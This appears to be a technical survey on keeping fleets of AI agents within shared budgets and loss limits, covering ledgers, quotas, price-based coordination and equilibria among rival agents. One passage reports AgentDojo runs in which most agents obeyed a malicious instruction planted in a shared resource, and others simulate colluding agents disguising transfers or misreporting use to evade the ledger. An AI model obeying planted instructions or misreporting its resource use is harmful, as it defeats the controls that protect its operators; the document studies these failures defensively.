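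A crash can leave an agent's resource use permanently unknown. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer that carries out agents' actions, which reserves the largest permitted use before it contacts an outside service. If the action certainly never started, the runtime releases the reservation. If the action finished, it charges the observed use. If the program crashed in between and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum, because the service may have acted even though no answer came back. This may deduct units that nobody used, but it prevents any unit from being spent twice.

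Zhang also distinguishes a reservation from a quick preliminary check, which rejects requests that clearly exceed the budget but sets nothing aside. Two agents could both pass this check and together exceed a shared budget, so the check alone cannot protect it. Every charge counts against the agent's own budget and the budgets of all the agents above it, so an agent gains no extra budget by creating helpers.

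An agent that reserves units and then stalls blocks the other agents, so Mohammadi proposes that reservations expire. But if a reservation lapses while the action is still on its way, the ledger may allocate the same units to a second agent, and both actions may go through. Expiry is safe only if the enforcer also refuses any action whose reservation has lapsed.

### Overruns in existing software

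Budget overruns recur across agent software. Khan searched public issue trackers and documented 63 confirmed incidents in 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. In the costliest, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. Ye and Tan describe a larger case from late 2025, in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

These cases show that the failure recurs, but they cannot show how common it is. Khan selected projects partly because their trackers mentioned cost problems, and searched them for words such as "budget" and "runaway". In a second sample, drawn by popularity, 12 of 20 projects had at least one likely case, but only one person classified the cases. Neither sample includes companies' private systems.

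Most of the entries don't involve a race between agents. Khan grouped all 110 by cause, counting 63 incidents and 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retries that never stop account for 27 entries, poor visibility of costs for 22, and problems with delegation to several agents for 11. Two people independently sorted the entries and agreed only moderately, so the exact counts mean little. But a spending cap on a single agent would limit the losses in many of these cases, and only a minority need coordination between agents.

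For that minority, Khan reproduced the race in Python by having several sub-agents draw on one counter. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, which lets only one task at a time check and change the counter, and in none of the 30 runs with one.

Khan's own system, written in the programming language Rust, prevents the mistake before the program runs. Each budget is an object with exactly one owner, and splitting it uses up the original. A program that hands the same budget to two sub-agents does not compile. If a program loses track of a piece, that piece goes unspent, which wastes part of the budget but cannot push the total over the cap. In a direct comparison, the Rust system, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts all stayed within the cap. The Rust version's advantage is that a programmer cannot forget the lock.

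### A budget for losses that cannot be undone

Some limits apply to risk instead of spending. A company may be able to cancel one order for a full refund and be stuck with another. Mohammadi proposes charging each action for its residual loss, the loss that remains after every refund and cancellation. Since this loss is uncertain, the charge is the amount that the loss will stay below in 95 cases out of 100.

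The test simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to bear $250,000 of such losses over a trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. A typical order was worth about $15,000, and on average the company could recover three quarters of the value. The expected loss on such an order was therefore $3,750, but the ledger charged 52 per cent of the price, or $7,800. The agents ordered rarely for most of the day. Then, for a short period, a supplier's price alert made each of them a hundred times as likely to buy.

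When each order was checked separately, the company exceeded its loss tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every order was within the rules. Losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the ledger, the company never exceeded its tolerance, and losses averaged 0.48 times that amount. Separate checks failed because of the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the ledger, losses stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerance for all fleet sizes.

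The figure of 0.48 is the average loss on each dollar ordered, 25 cents, divided by the 52 cents the ledger charges for it. When the ledger is full, losses in an average run therefore use about half of the tolerance, leaving the rest as a margin for bad luck.

Attackers got an entire $1.5 million transfer past the separate checks by splitting it into small pieces. The shared ledger let through $459,000 however finely they split it, because the charges for the pieces add up to the charge for the whole. Capping each agent at 5 per cent of the budget reduced this to $200,000. The caps of the 40 colluding agents in this test add up to twice the budget, so they could not have protected the total without the ledger.

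Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all agents once losses reach the tolerance. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When information arrived 50 time steps late, a delay as long as the buying rush, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance. A breaker reacts to losses that have already happened, and the company cannot take back the orders that caused them.

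#### The cost to legitimate work

The ledger admitted all the routine orders before the rush but only 14 per cent of those during it. The refused orders were as legitimate as the admitted ones, since each agent had a good reason to buy when prices were rising. Once the rush had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait until the next period. A larger budget admits more orders, but a ledger with a limit of twice the tolerance allowed excessive losses in up to a third of runs.

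Human approval can recover some of the lost work. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 further actions per period restored 93 per cent of the routine orders after the rush, for an extra $75,000 of exposure that the company had knowingly accepted. Sub-budgets protect one group of agents from another. When a rogue workflow drained a common ledger, a legitimate one could complete only 48 per cent of its work, against 89 per cent with a sub-budget of 60 per cent of the total. The simulation left out refunds for cancelled orders, so it probably overstates how much useful work a real ledger would block.

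#### When the charges are wrong

The ledger's guarantee covers the charges it records, so actual losses stay within the tolerance only if those charges are high enough. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs, and the ledger showed no sign of trouble. When charges were four times the correct level, only 5 per cent of the proposed value went through. Overcharging is easier to notice because people complain when their orders fail.

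Flat charges avoid the need to classify actions but waste much of the budget. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, separate charges for each type let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value. But agents can exploit separate charges by disguising one type as the other. Colluding agents that passed off final transfers as refundable moved $1 million and exceeded the tolerance in 77 per cent of runs. Mohammadi's remedy is to have the runtime classify each action by the tool and address it calls, and charge anything it doesn't recognise at the highest matching rate.

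Setting the right charge is harder when losses rise together. If the event that triggers the rush also makes orders harder to cancel, the company may recover only a quarter of their value instead of three quarters. The average loss is then 75 cents per dollar ordered, well above the 52 cents recorded in the ledger. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of these runs, even though the recorded total stayed within the budget. Raising the charges at the start of the rush solves this only if the system detects the rush almost immediately. When detection took five steps in a 50-step rush, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and a ten-step delay was as bad as no detection.

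It therefore matters how often agents act together. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which outside action, such as a payment or a deletion, an agent took. This is weak evidence, because agents with the same task ought to do the same thing. The AgentDojo runs are stronger evidence, because agents with different tasks came across the same malicious instruction planted in a shared resource, and on average 84 per cent of them carried out the same outside action. Even for the least effective of the 35 instructions, the share was 48 per cent. These records support the assumption that a common trigger produces common behaviour, but they do not show whether the resulting losses also become harder to recover, which is the case in which the ledger failed.

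### One budget across several machines

On a single machine, a ledger adds almost no delay. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge across three levels of budget, while a language model takes seconds to answer. The ledger in that test kept everything in memory, so a crash would have erased its totals. A durable ledger also has to write every payment to a log.

When the agents run on several machines, the simplest arrangement is to keep the ledger on one of them. Each request then has to cross the network, and if the ledger's machine fails or the connection breaks, the other agents have to stop or spend unchecked. Zhang accepts a similar restriction in Agent libOS, where only one runtime at a time may write to a store.

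A ledger copied across several machines survives the loss of one, but the copies have to agree before they admit a charge that might break the limit. Mohammadi mentions this drawback but does not measure it. Bailis and colleagues estimate a maximum of about 12 conflicting transactions per second between Virginia and Oregon, which gives a rough idea of how much the need for agreement could slow a ledger. Ten agents that each spend every few seconds would stay within that rate, but a thousand agents that each spend once every ten seconds would exceed it, with 100 requests per second. Copies that admit charges first and compare their totals later avoid the delay, but they can only report overspending, not prevent it.

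Quotas need far less communication than a ledger, and each machine can keep spending its share even when the network fails. Khan recommends a distributed quota service for budgets that span several machines, because the Rust system protects a budget only within a single process.

A machine that stops responding may have crashed, or it may still be spending normally behind a broken connection. The other machines can't tell which, so they can't safely reuse its share straight away. Lending each share for a limited time solves this if the unresponsive machine is certain to stop spending when the time is up, which requires a reliable clock. Shorter loans return unused money sooner, but machines must renew them more often, and a machine that can't renew has to stop work earlier.

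## Can prices keep agents within a common limit?

Prices can bring agents to a common limit, and even to the best split of it, but total use may exceed the limit for many rounds first. A price makes use less attractive but can't block an action as a ledger can, so whether agents stay within the limit depends on how they respond to the price. The advantage of prices over quotas is that they also determine which agent should get a unit when several want it.

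### How a price splits the problem

In the standard problem, the agents maximise Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) while keeping Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) at or below b. Dual decomposition replaces the limit with a price λ, zero or positive, on each unit of use. Subtracting λ times the excess from the total benefit gives a function called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) − b).

Grouping the same terms by agent gives

L(x, λ) = Σ [fᵢ(xᵢ) − λgᵢ(xᵢ)] + λb.

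For a given price λ, λb is constant and each bracket depends on only one agent's action. Each agent can therefore maximise its own bracket, which is its benefit minus the charge for what it uses, without knowing anything about the others. In the example with three agents and 12 units, agent i takes aᵢ − λ units, or none if the price is above aᵢ.

Let q(λ) be the highest value of L at price λ. For any joint action within the limit, the excess is zero or negative, so L is at least the total benefit. Therefore q(λ) is never below the best feasible benefit. To find the right price, we solve the dual problem, which is to choose λ so that this upper bound is as low as possible.

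The slope of q at λ is b minus the total use at that price. If use exceeds b, a higher price lowers the bound, and if use falls short of b, a lower price does. This gives the update rule

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (total use − b)),

where the step s sets how strongly the price reacts. In the example, q is 58 at a price of 0, 52 at a price of 2, and 58 again at a price of 4. The lowest value, 52, equals the benefit of the best split, which the agents choose of their own accord at that price.

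The rule requires a coordinator to add up the agents' use and announce the new price. Simonetto and Jamali-Rad (2015), in *Primal Recovery from Consensus-Based Dual Decomposition for Distributed Convex Optimization*, call this coordinator a master node and show how agents can do without it by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In the version by Falsone and colleagues, each agent keeps its own estimate of the price, averages it with its neighbours' estimates, and then adjusts it for its own use. The agents share only their price estimates, so they don't disclose their benefits or their use.

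### When no price is right

The lowest upper bound equals the best feasible benefit if the problem is convex and meets Slater's condition. Convexity means, roughly, that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before it, and that an agent that can take two amounts can also take any amount in between. Slater's condition is that some joint action leaves part of the limit unused. For linear limits, such as a limit on a sum, Falsone and colleagues require only that some joint action stays within the limits.

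Without convexity, there may be no price that produces the best split. Suppose three agents share a limit of 12 units, and each has a job that needs 5 units, brings a benefit of 10, and can't run in part. Two jobs fit within the limit, for a total benefit of 20. At any price below 2 per unit, all three agents run their jobs and use 15 units, and at any price above 2, none of them does. At exactly 2, they are indifferent, so the price doesn't determine which two should run their jobs. The lowest upper bound that a price can give on the total benefit is 24, which is what the agents would get if they could run 2.4 jobs. The difference between this bound and the achievable 20 is called the duality gap.

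*Discrete-Choice Multi-agent Optimization* (Majumdar, Qin and Pournaras, 2024) studies such all-or-nothing choices in energy use, bike sharing and drone sensing, where each agent picks one of several fixed plans. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of agents grows. The agents can't be certain they have met the limits until they add up their plans. In the paper's heuristic, agents start with the plans that seem most likely to respect the limits. If the total still breaks one, they change the order in which they choose and try again, until they succeed or a stopping rule ends the search. Once they succeed, they look for better combinations that are still valid. The limits hold only if the search finds a valid combination, which the heuristic does not guarantee.

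Slater's condition rules out another failure, in which the price rises without limit. Suppose an agent gets a benefit of x from an action that uses x² units of a resource, and no units are available. The only valid action is x = 0. But at price λ the agent chooses x = 1/(2λ), which is positive however high the price is. Use therefore exceeds the limit in every round, and the price keeps rising. Simonetto and Jamali-Rad need Slater's condition because their convergence proof relies on prices staying bounded.

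### Twelve units under a changing price

The example meets both conditions, but the agents can still exceed the limit before the price reaches the right level. The table shows the results of the update rule for different starting prices and step sizes.

| Starting price | Step | Total use in the first four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 18, 14.4, 12.96, 12.38 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6, 9.6, 11.04, 11.62 |
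| 4 | 0.5 | 6, 15, 10.5, 12.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6, 18, 4.4, 18 |

If the price starts at 0, as Falsone and colleagues suggest, total use exceeds the limit of 12 in every round, although the excess shrinks towards zero. If the price starts at 4 and the step is the same, total use approaches 12 from below and never exceeds it. A step of 0.5 from that second start is too large to keep use within the limit, and use jumps to 15 in the second round. With a step of 0.8, the price never settles, and use keeps alternating between 18 and 4.4.

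As long as all three agents are buying, total use is 18 − 3λ, and each update multiplies its distance from the limit of 12 by 1 − 3s. With a step below 1/3, this factor is positive, so use stays on the side of the limit where it started. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the factor is negative, so use swings from one side to the other, but by less each time. Above 2/3, the swings grow until the price reaches zero or some agents stop buying.

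The convergence theorem therefore concerns only where the sequence ends. To keep the agents within the limit along the way, the designer must choose a high enough starting price and a small enough step, which requires knowing how strongly the agents react to prices. The agents may not have disclosed this. A high starting price also lowers the total benefit at first. At a price of 4, the agents take 0, 2 and 4 units, for a total benefit of 34 instead of 52.

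Even a settled price does not prevent agents from exceeding the limit when demand changes. If agent 2 now values its first unit at 9 instead of 6, it takes 7 units at the old price of 2, and total use rises to 15. The new price should be 3, but the update rule raises it only after the excess has occurred.

### Averaging past choices

In some problems, the agents' choices never settle even though the price does. Suppose two agents share a limit of 12 units, and each gains 3 points per unit for up to 8 units. They take 16 units in total when the price is below 3 and none when it is above 3. Once the price is close to 3, their total use jumps between 16 and 0.

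The usual remedy is primal recovery, in which each agent uses the average of its past choices as its plan. In this example, a round at 16 raises the price by 4s and a round at 0 lowers it by 12s. Over time there are three rounds at 16 for every round at 0, so average use approaches 12.

The excess of the average plan has a simple bound. Each round adds at least s times that round's excess to the price, so after k rounds the excesses add up to at most λ/s. The average choice therefore exceeds the limit by at most

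λ / (s × k).

Since the price stays bounded, this shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Convexity also matters, because the average of several valid choices must itself be valid. For example, an agent that must run a whole job or none cannot run an average of 0.8 jobs.

Averaging slows convergence when the choices would have settled without it. In the 12-unit example, starting from a price of 0 with step 0.2, the tenth choice is within 0.002 units of the limit, but the average of the first ten choices is still 13 units.

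With a constant step, the average plan may also stay slightly worse than the optimum. Simonetto and Jamali-Rad bound this error by an amount proportional to the step. Falsone and colleagues remove it by shrinking the step over time. Simonetto and Jamali-Rad prefer a constant step because a shrinking one makes the method adapt more and more slowly when the problem changes.

The average plan does not help agents that act during the calculation. They exceed the limit in three rounds out of four, using 16 units each time, even though their average use stays within it.

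### Tightening the limit

The designer can also set the target below the limit to leave a margin for overshoot. With a starting price of 4 and a step of 0.5, the agents' total use reached 15 units when the target was 12. With a target of 10, they use 6, 12, 9 and 10.5 units in successive rounds, and no round exceeds 12.

This margin lowers the agents' total benefit to 47.3 once the price settles, because they use only 10 units. Equal quotas of 4 would give them slightly more, 48. A smaller margin reduces the benefit less but covers less overshoot. If the price starts at 0, the agents use 18 units in the first round whatever the target is.

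To choose the smallest safe margin, the designer must know in advance how far the agents will overshoot. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method that constructs such a margin, but it works only for linear limits in which every coefficient is 0 or 1.

### Moving quotas instead of prices

Primal decomposition divides a fixed total into quotas and adjusts each agent's quota. Each agent solves its own problem within its quota and reports its marginal value, meaning what a little more quota would be worth to it. Quota then moves from agents with low marginal values to agents with high ones.

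Suppose the agents in the example start from equal quotas, and each quota changes by half the difference between the agent's marginal value and the average.

| Round | Quotas | Marginal values | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 48 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 51 |
| 3 | 2.5, 4, 5.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 51.75 |
| In the limit | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 52 |

The quotas add up to 12 in every round, so the limit holds even if the agents act on each round's figures. A badly chosen step now usually lowers the total benefit instead of breaking the limit. For example, if each quota changes by twice the difference, the quotas alternate forever between 4, 4, 4 and 0, 4, 8, and the total benefit stays at 48.

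Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm*, show how agents can do this without a coordinator. Each agent i keeps a number yᵢ, and its quota is its initial share minus the sum of yᵢ − yⱼ over its neighbours j. Agent j's quota gains the yᵢ − yⱼ that agent i's loses, so the quotas always add up to the same total.

If cᵢ is agent i's marginal value, yᵢ changes at the rate

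−k Σ (cᵢ − cⱼ), summed over its neighbours j,

where k is a positive constant. An agent that values quota more than its neighbours do lowers its yᵢ and so gains quota from them. Tan and colleagues prove that the choices converge to an optimum and that the shared constraints hold throughout. Their proof assumes that time is continuous and that all agents exchange and use their numbers at the same instant. Real computers approximate this with short, synchronised steps. If one agent used an old copy of its neighbour's number, the transfers would no longer cancel, and the quotas could briefly exceed the limit.

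Liu and colleagues work in separate rounds from the start and also prove a bound on how fast the benefit approaches its best value. If each agent's cost function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the shortfall from that value after t rounds is at most proportional to 1/t². For other convex costs, the bound is proportional to 1/√t. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about three times as many rounds with strongly convex costs and a hundred times as many with other convex costs.

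These violation-free algorithms require the shared constraints to be linear and every agent to be able to meet any quota it might receive. The second requirement can fail in the 12-unit example, because no agent can use a negative amount. If each quota changes by three times the difference, the quotas go from 4, 4, 4 to −2, 4, 10. They still add up to 12, but agent 1 can't meet its quota, and the other two may use 14 units between them. Liu and colleagues offer a relaxed version for agents that can't always meet their quotas, but it doesn't guarantee that every round stays within the limit.

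*Constraint Coupled Distributed Optimization* (Notarnicola and Notarstefano, 2017) allows such violations from the outset. Agents may exceed their quotas for a penalty of M per unit, where M must be larger than the right price. With M at 3 and quotas of 4, 4 and 4, agent 3 would take a fifth unit, because each part of that unit is worth more to it than the penalty, and total use would be 13. The method needs no averaging and no guarantee that agents can comply with every quota, but violations disappear only as the number of iterations grows without bound.

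### What recent methods prove

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 make these calculations faster and less demanding on the network, but they don't keep every round within the limit.

Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An Accelerated Distributed Optimization with Equality and Inequality Coupling Constraints*, use momentum, so that each price update also accounts for the direction of earlier ones. After N rounds, both the shortfall from the optimum and the violation of the constraints are at most proportional to 1/N, a bound that shrinks but never reaches zero. It applies to the agents' latest choices, without averaging. In a simulation with 20 agents, the cost error fell to a thousandth of its initial value after about 1,200 rounds, and the violation also shrank faster than with the competing algorithms.

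In *A Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization Algorithm for Problems with Coupling Constraints* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agents save bandwidth by sending rounded or otherwise compressed messages. The algorithm still converges linearly, meaning a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. The proof covers only strongly convex, smooth costs and constraints that require exact equality, such as electricity supply matching demand.

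Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Distributed Optimization with Coupled Constraints over Time-Varying Digraph*, combine prices with shifting quotas for networks whose links change over time and may carry messages in only one direction. The quotas always add up to the common limit, but agents may exceed them during the calculation. Kim and Ahn explain that it is difficult for a network without a coordinator to maintain that total while giving each agent a quota it can meet.

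| Method | Proven convergence | Shared constraint during the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1/t² or 1/√t, depending on the costs | holds in every round |
| Tan and colleagues | reaches the optimum in the limit | holds throughout |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1/N for the latest choice | violation shrinks as 1/N |
| Duan and colleagues | linear | holds in the limit |
| Kim and Ahn | 1/k for the pricing problem, no rate for the choices | holds in the limit |

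Qiu and colleagues' method with a small margin may be enough for a budget that the agents plan overnight. When the users of a power line respond to every update, the methods that keep them within the limit throughout are safer, if their assumptions hold.

### Congestion prices on the internet

Internet congestion control applies the same idea on a large scale. Many senders share links of limited capacity without knowing what the others are doing. *Rate control for communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) formulates this as a pricing problem. Each user chooses how much to pay per unit of time, and each link charges a price that rises with its load. Each user's sending rate settles at their payment divided by the total price along their route. For example, if three users pay 1, 2 and 3 to share a link of 12 units, the price is 0.5 and their rates are 2, 4 and 6.

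Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control*, applied dual decomposition directly. Each link updates its price from the traffic it measures, and each sender responds to the sum of the prices along its route. The links need no information about what the data is worth. They proved that this method converges if the step is small enough. The permitted step gets smaller as more senders share a link or their routes get longer. For three senders on one link who respond like the agents in the example, the bound is 2/3, the step at which the swings in that example stopped shrinking.

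A link's queue behaves much like such a price. It grows when traffic exceeds capacity and shrinks when there is spare capacity, so its length adds up past excesses as the update rule does. Senders that slow down when delays or losses increase are therefore responding to a price, even though nobody calculates it. TCP, which has long governed most internet traffic, cuts its sending rate when packets are lost. Its standard form is older than this theory and only approximates it.

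Overshoot does limited harm on the internet because queues absorb short bursts. When a queue is full, the link drops packets and the senders resend them. The link cannot carry more than its capacity whatever the senders do, so the hardware enforces the limit and the price signal only reduces the number of packets dropped. An electricity line has no queue to absorb an overload.

### When an agent ignores the price or misreports its use

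Suppose agent 3 ignores the price and always takes its preferred 8 units. If the price-setter measures total use correctly, the price rises until the other two cut their use enough to bring the total back to 12. It settles at 3, where the agents take 1, 3 and 8 units. Agent 3's benefit rises from 30 to 32, while agent 1's falls from 6 to 3.5 and agent 2's from 16 to 13.5. Similarly, internet senders that don't slow down take capacity from those that do.

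Prices cannot keep the agents within the limit if agent 2 ignores them as well. Agents 2 and 3 then take 14 units together, which exceeds the limit even when agent 1 takes nothing. The price keeps rising forever without reducing the total enough.

Real payments would give agent 3 a reason to take less. At a price of 3, it keeps 8 points after paying for 8 units, but would keep 12.5 if it took only 5. In most of the distributed algorithms above, however, nobody pays the price. It is only a number in a calculation, and the agents respond to it because the designer programmed them to.

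False reports are harder to notice. Suppose agent 3 responds to the price but reports only half of its use. The price then settles at 0.8, where total reported use is exactly 12. Actual use stays at 15.6 because the update rule relies on the reported figures. A meter on the shared line would reveal the excess, just as an internet link measures its own traffic. In the scheme by Falsone and colleagues, each agent adjusts the price for its own use and nobody measures the total. This privacy is part of the scheme's appeal, but it makes false reports hard to detect.

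Lying about marginal values does less damage when agents exchange quotas. If agent 3 behaves as if its first unit were worth 11 instead of 8, the quotas settle at 1, 3 and 8. Agent 3 gains at the others' expense, exactly as it did by ignoring the price, but the quotas still add up to 12. An agent can break the limit only by exceeding its quota, which an enforcer can check by measuring that agent's use alone.

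## What happens when the agents are rivals?

Rivals that share an enforced limit can settle on a way of splitting it that none of them can improve for itself by changing only its own actions. Many such splits usually exist, and some leave the group much worse off than others. Charging every rival the same price selects one split, but rivals left to themselves have no obvious reason to arrive at it.

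A rival here is an agent that takes whatever action benefits it most, given what the others do. It need not be hostile, but it follows a designer's algorithm only if it gains by doing so. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. If nothing limits the three agents in the 12-unit example, their only Nash equilibrium is 4, 6 and 8 units, a total of 18.

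### An equilibrium that presupposes an enforcer

A generalised Nash equilibrium takes the limit into account. Let uᵢ be agent i's benefit, which may now depend on the others' actions as well as its own. Write x₋ᵢ for the others' actions, and Cᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for the set of actions that agent i can take without breaking the shared constraint, given what the others are doing. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, define the equilibrium as a joint action x that satisfies the constraint and for which, for every agent i,

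uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every xᵢ′ in Cᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

The best split, 2, 4 and 6, meets this definition. Agent 1 would like to go back to 4 units, but that would raise the total to 14, so 4 is not in C₁ and the definition excludes the move. Something must still stop agent 1 from making it. The definition therefore describes how rivals behave when the limit is enforced, and gives no reason to think they would respect it otherwise.

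### When an equilibrium exists

Gerard Debreu introduced games of this kind in 1952. In his version, each agent may have its own constraint, which depends on what the others do. According to Jordan and Kamgarpour, his proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that every agent has at least one permitted action, whatever the others choose. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), Arrow and Debreu used such a game, which they called an abstract economy, to prove that a competitive economy can be in equilibrium. Consumers in their model can't spend more than their income at market prices, and part of that income is a share of firms' profits. Each consumer's budget therefore depends on what everybody else does.

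Debreu's assumption fails in the 12-unit example. If agents 2 and 3 take 6 and 8 units, the total is already 14, and nothing agent 1 does can bring it back to 12. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) proves that an equilibrium exists without this assumption when all agents share the same constraints. Each agent's benefit must be concave in its own action, which means that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before. The set of permitted joint actions must be convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted joint actions is also permitted. The example meets both conditions.

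### Many equilibria, some much worse than others

Any split that uses all 12 units and gives no agent more than it wants is an equilibrium, because no units are left to take and no agent gains by taking less. A split that leaves some units unused is not an equilibrium. The three agents together want 18, so at least one of them wants more and can take it.

| Units taken by agents 1, 2, 3 | Benefits | Total benefit | Value of a little more to each |
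|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 6, 16, 30 | 52 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 8, 16, 24 | 48 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 0, 16, 32 | 48 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 4, 6, 2 | 8, 18, 14 | 40 | 0, 0, 6 |

In every equilibrium, the agents together get 6 units less than they want. If agent i gets sᵢ units less than it wants, the total benefit is 58 − Σ sᵢ²/2. This is highest, at 52, when each agent is 2 units short, and lowest, at 40, when the whole shortage falls on agent 2 or agent 3.

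A ledger that serves requests in order of arrival can enforce a shared limit, but the order determines how much each agent gets, so an agent can get its best or worst outcome depending on when it asks. If agent 1 asks first and agent 3 last, agents 1, 2 and 3 get 4, 6 and 2 respectively. In the reverse order, they get 0, 4 and 8. The ledger keeps the total at 12 in both cases, and afterwards no agent can improve its position alone.

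### One price for everyone

The last column of the table gives each agent's marginal value, which serves as its own price for the shared limit. These prices differ at most equilibria. A variational equilibrium is one where they are all equal. In the example, this happens only at 2, 4 and 6, where the price is 2.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, give a formal definition in terms of costs. In terms of benefits, it requires a joint action x within the constraint such that

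Σ uᵢ′(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every joint action y within the constraint,

where uᵢ′ is the rate at which agent i's benefit rises with its own action. The ordinary definition considers changes by one agent at a time, while this one also considers joint changes. At 4, 6 and 2, suppose agent 1 gives up one unit and agent 3 takes it. The sum is then 0 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = 6, so the split fails. At 2, 4 and 6 the sum is 2 × (Σyᵢ − 12), which is never positive within the limit. In games with convex costs, every variational equilibrium is also a generalised Nash equilibrium.

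Rosen's normalised equilibria are a wider class than the variational equilibria. The agents' prices are in fixed proportions, and equal prices give the variational equilibrium. In the 12-unit example, prices in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3 lead to the split 3, 4 and 5, with a total benefit of 51. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2026) uses these proportions to search among equilibria.

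In the example, the variational equilibrium is also the best split, but only because neither agent's use directly affects the other's benefit. Suppose instead that two agents share a line with a capacity of 10 units, and congestion makes each unit worth less as total use rises. Agent i's benefit is xᵢ(12 − x₁ − x₂). The only equilibrium is 4 units each, which is below the limit in total, so the price is zero and each agent gets a benefit of 16. If each took 3 units, each would get 18. Both agents therefore use too much, even though they stay within the limit and the enforcer has no request to refuse. A charge of 3 per unit would lead them to take 3 units each, but a price that rises only when total use exceeds 10 would never reach 3.

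### Would rivals settle on the common price?

The best argument for expecting a variational equilibrium is that an enforcer needs little information to bring it about. It only has to post one price and adjust it in response to total use, following the earlier update rule. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, add that a single price gives violating the constraint a well-defined cost. With separate prices, the enforcer would need a basis for charging some agents more than others.

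Trade could lead to the same outcome. When the agents hold 4, 6 and 2 units, moving one unit from agent 1 to agent 3 lowers agent 1's score by half a point and raises agent 3's by five and a half. If the agents can pay one another, both gain from a sale at any price in between. Such trades remain possible until a little more is worth the same to every agent. But trade needs an enforcer too, since nobody would pay for a unit they could take for free.

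Without a posted price or a market, the agents stay at 4, 6 and 2. Agents 1 and 2 have all they want and no reason to give anything up, and the enforcer won't let agent 3 take more. The agents also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Agent 3 prefers one where it gets 8 units, and agent 1 prefers one where it gets 4. Computing the equilibrium is also hard to do without some coordination. *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games* (Flam and Ruszczynski, 2008) presents fairly decentralised algorithms, but they still need repeated coordination along the way to enforce the shared constraint.

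Even a posted price may not lead rivals to take 2, 4 and 6 units if they actually have to pay it. Arrow and Debreu assume perfect competition, in which everyone treats prices as unaffected by their own choices, and that is doubtful with three agents. Suppose the price always adjusts until total use is 12, and agent 3 works out how its own demand affects it. If agent 3 takes 6 units, the price is 2 and it has 18 points left after payment. If it takes only 4.5, the price falls to 1.25 and it has 20.25 left. The other two then take 2.75 and 4.75 units, so total use stays within the limit, but the total benefit before payments drops from 52 to about 50.3.

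Pustilnik and Borrelli deal with the choice between equilibria by having the agents agree on a rule beforehand. Their agents are robots that repeat a joint task, such as carrying a load, while each keeps its own costs. The robots always have a complete plan in reserve that is known to satisfy the constraints. They replace it only with a plan that leaves no robot worse off, and choose among the acceptable plans by a weighted sum of costs or by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the agents' gains. (A small constant added to each gain keeps the product from vanishing when one robot can't improve.)

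The outcome depends heavily on the plan the agents start from. If the three agents in the example begin at 4, 4 and 4, they can never move to 2, 4 and 6 under this rule, because agent 1 would lose 2 points. If they begin with nothing, Nash bargaining leads to about 3.1, 4.1 and 4.8 units and a total benefit of 50.7. This is more even than the variational equilibrium but slightly worse for the group. The rule also has to bind the agents. Pustilnik and Borrelli assume that all agents share the same records, apply the same rules and switch plans at the same moment.

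### Learning an equilibrium from payoffs

So far the agents have known how their benefits depend on their actions. In an electricity market or a congested network, they may observe only how well they did. With Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's methods, each agent needs to observe only its own payoff and how far the group is above or below the limit in each round. It doesn't have to see what the others do or know the formula for its own payoff.

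The methods add a player who sets the price and whose payoff rises with the price when use exceeds the limit. This replaces the shared constraint with a charge in the players' payoffs. A Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game gives a variational equilibrium of the original one.

Each agent keeps a central action and plays at random around it. If its payoff after the charge tends to be higher when it happens to play above the centre, it moves the centre up. The price follows a modified version of the earlier update rule:

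new λ = max(0, λ + s × (excess − ελ)),

where ε is a small positive number that shrinks over time. The term ελ damps the price. Without it the price player's payoff is a straight line in the price, with no curvature to pull the price towards a resting point, and the convergence proof breaks down.

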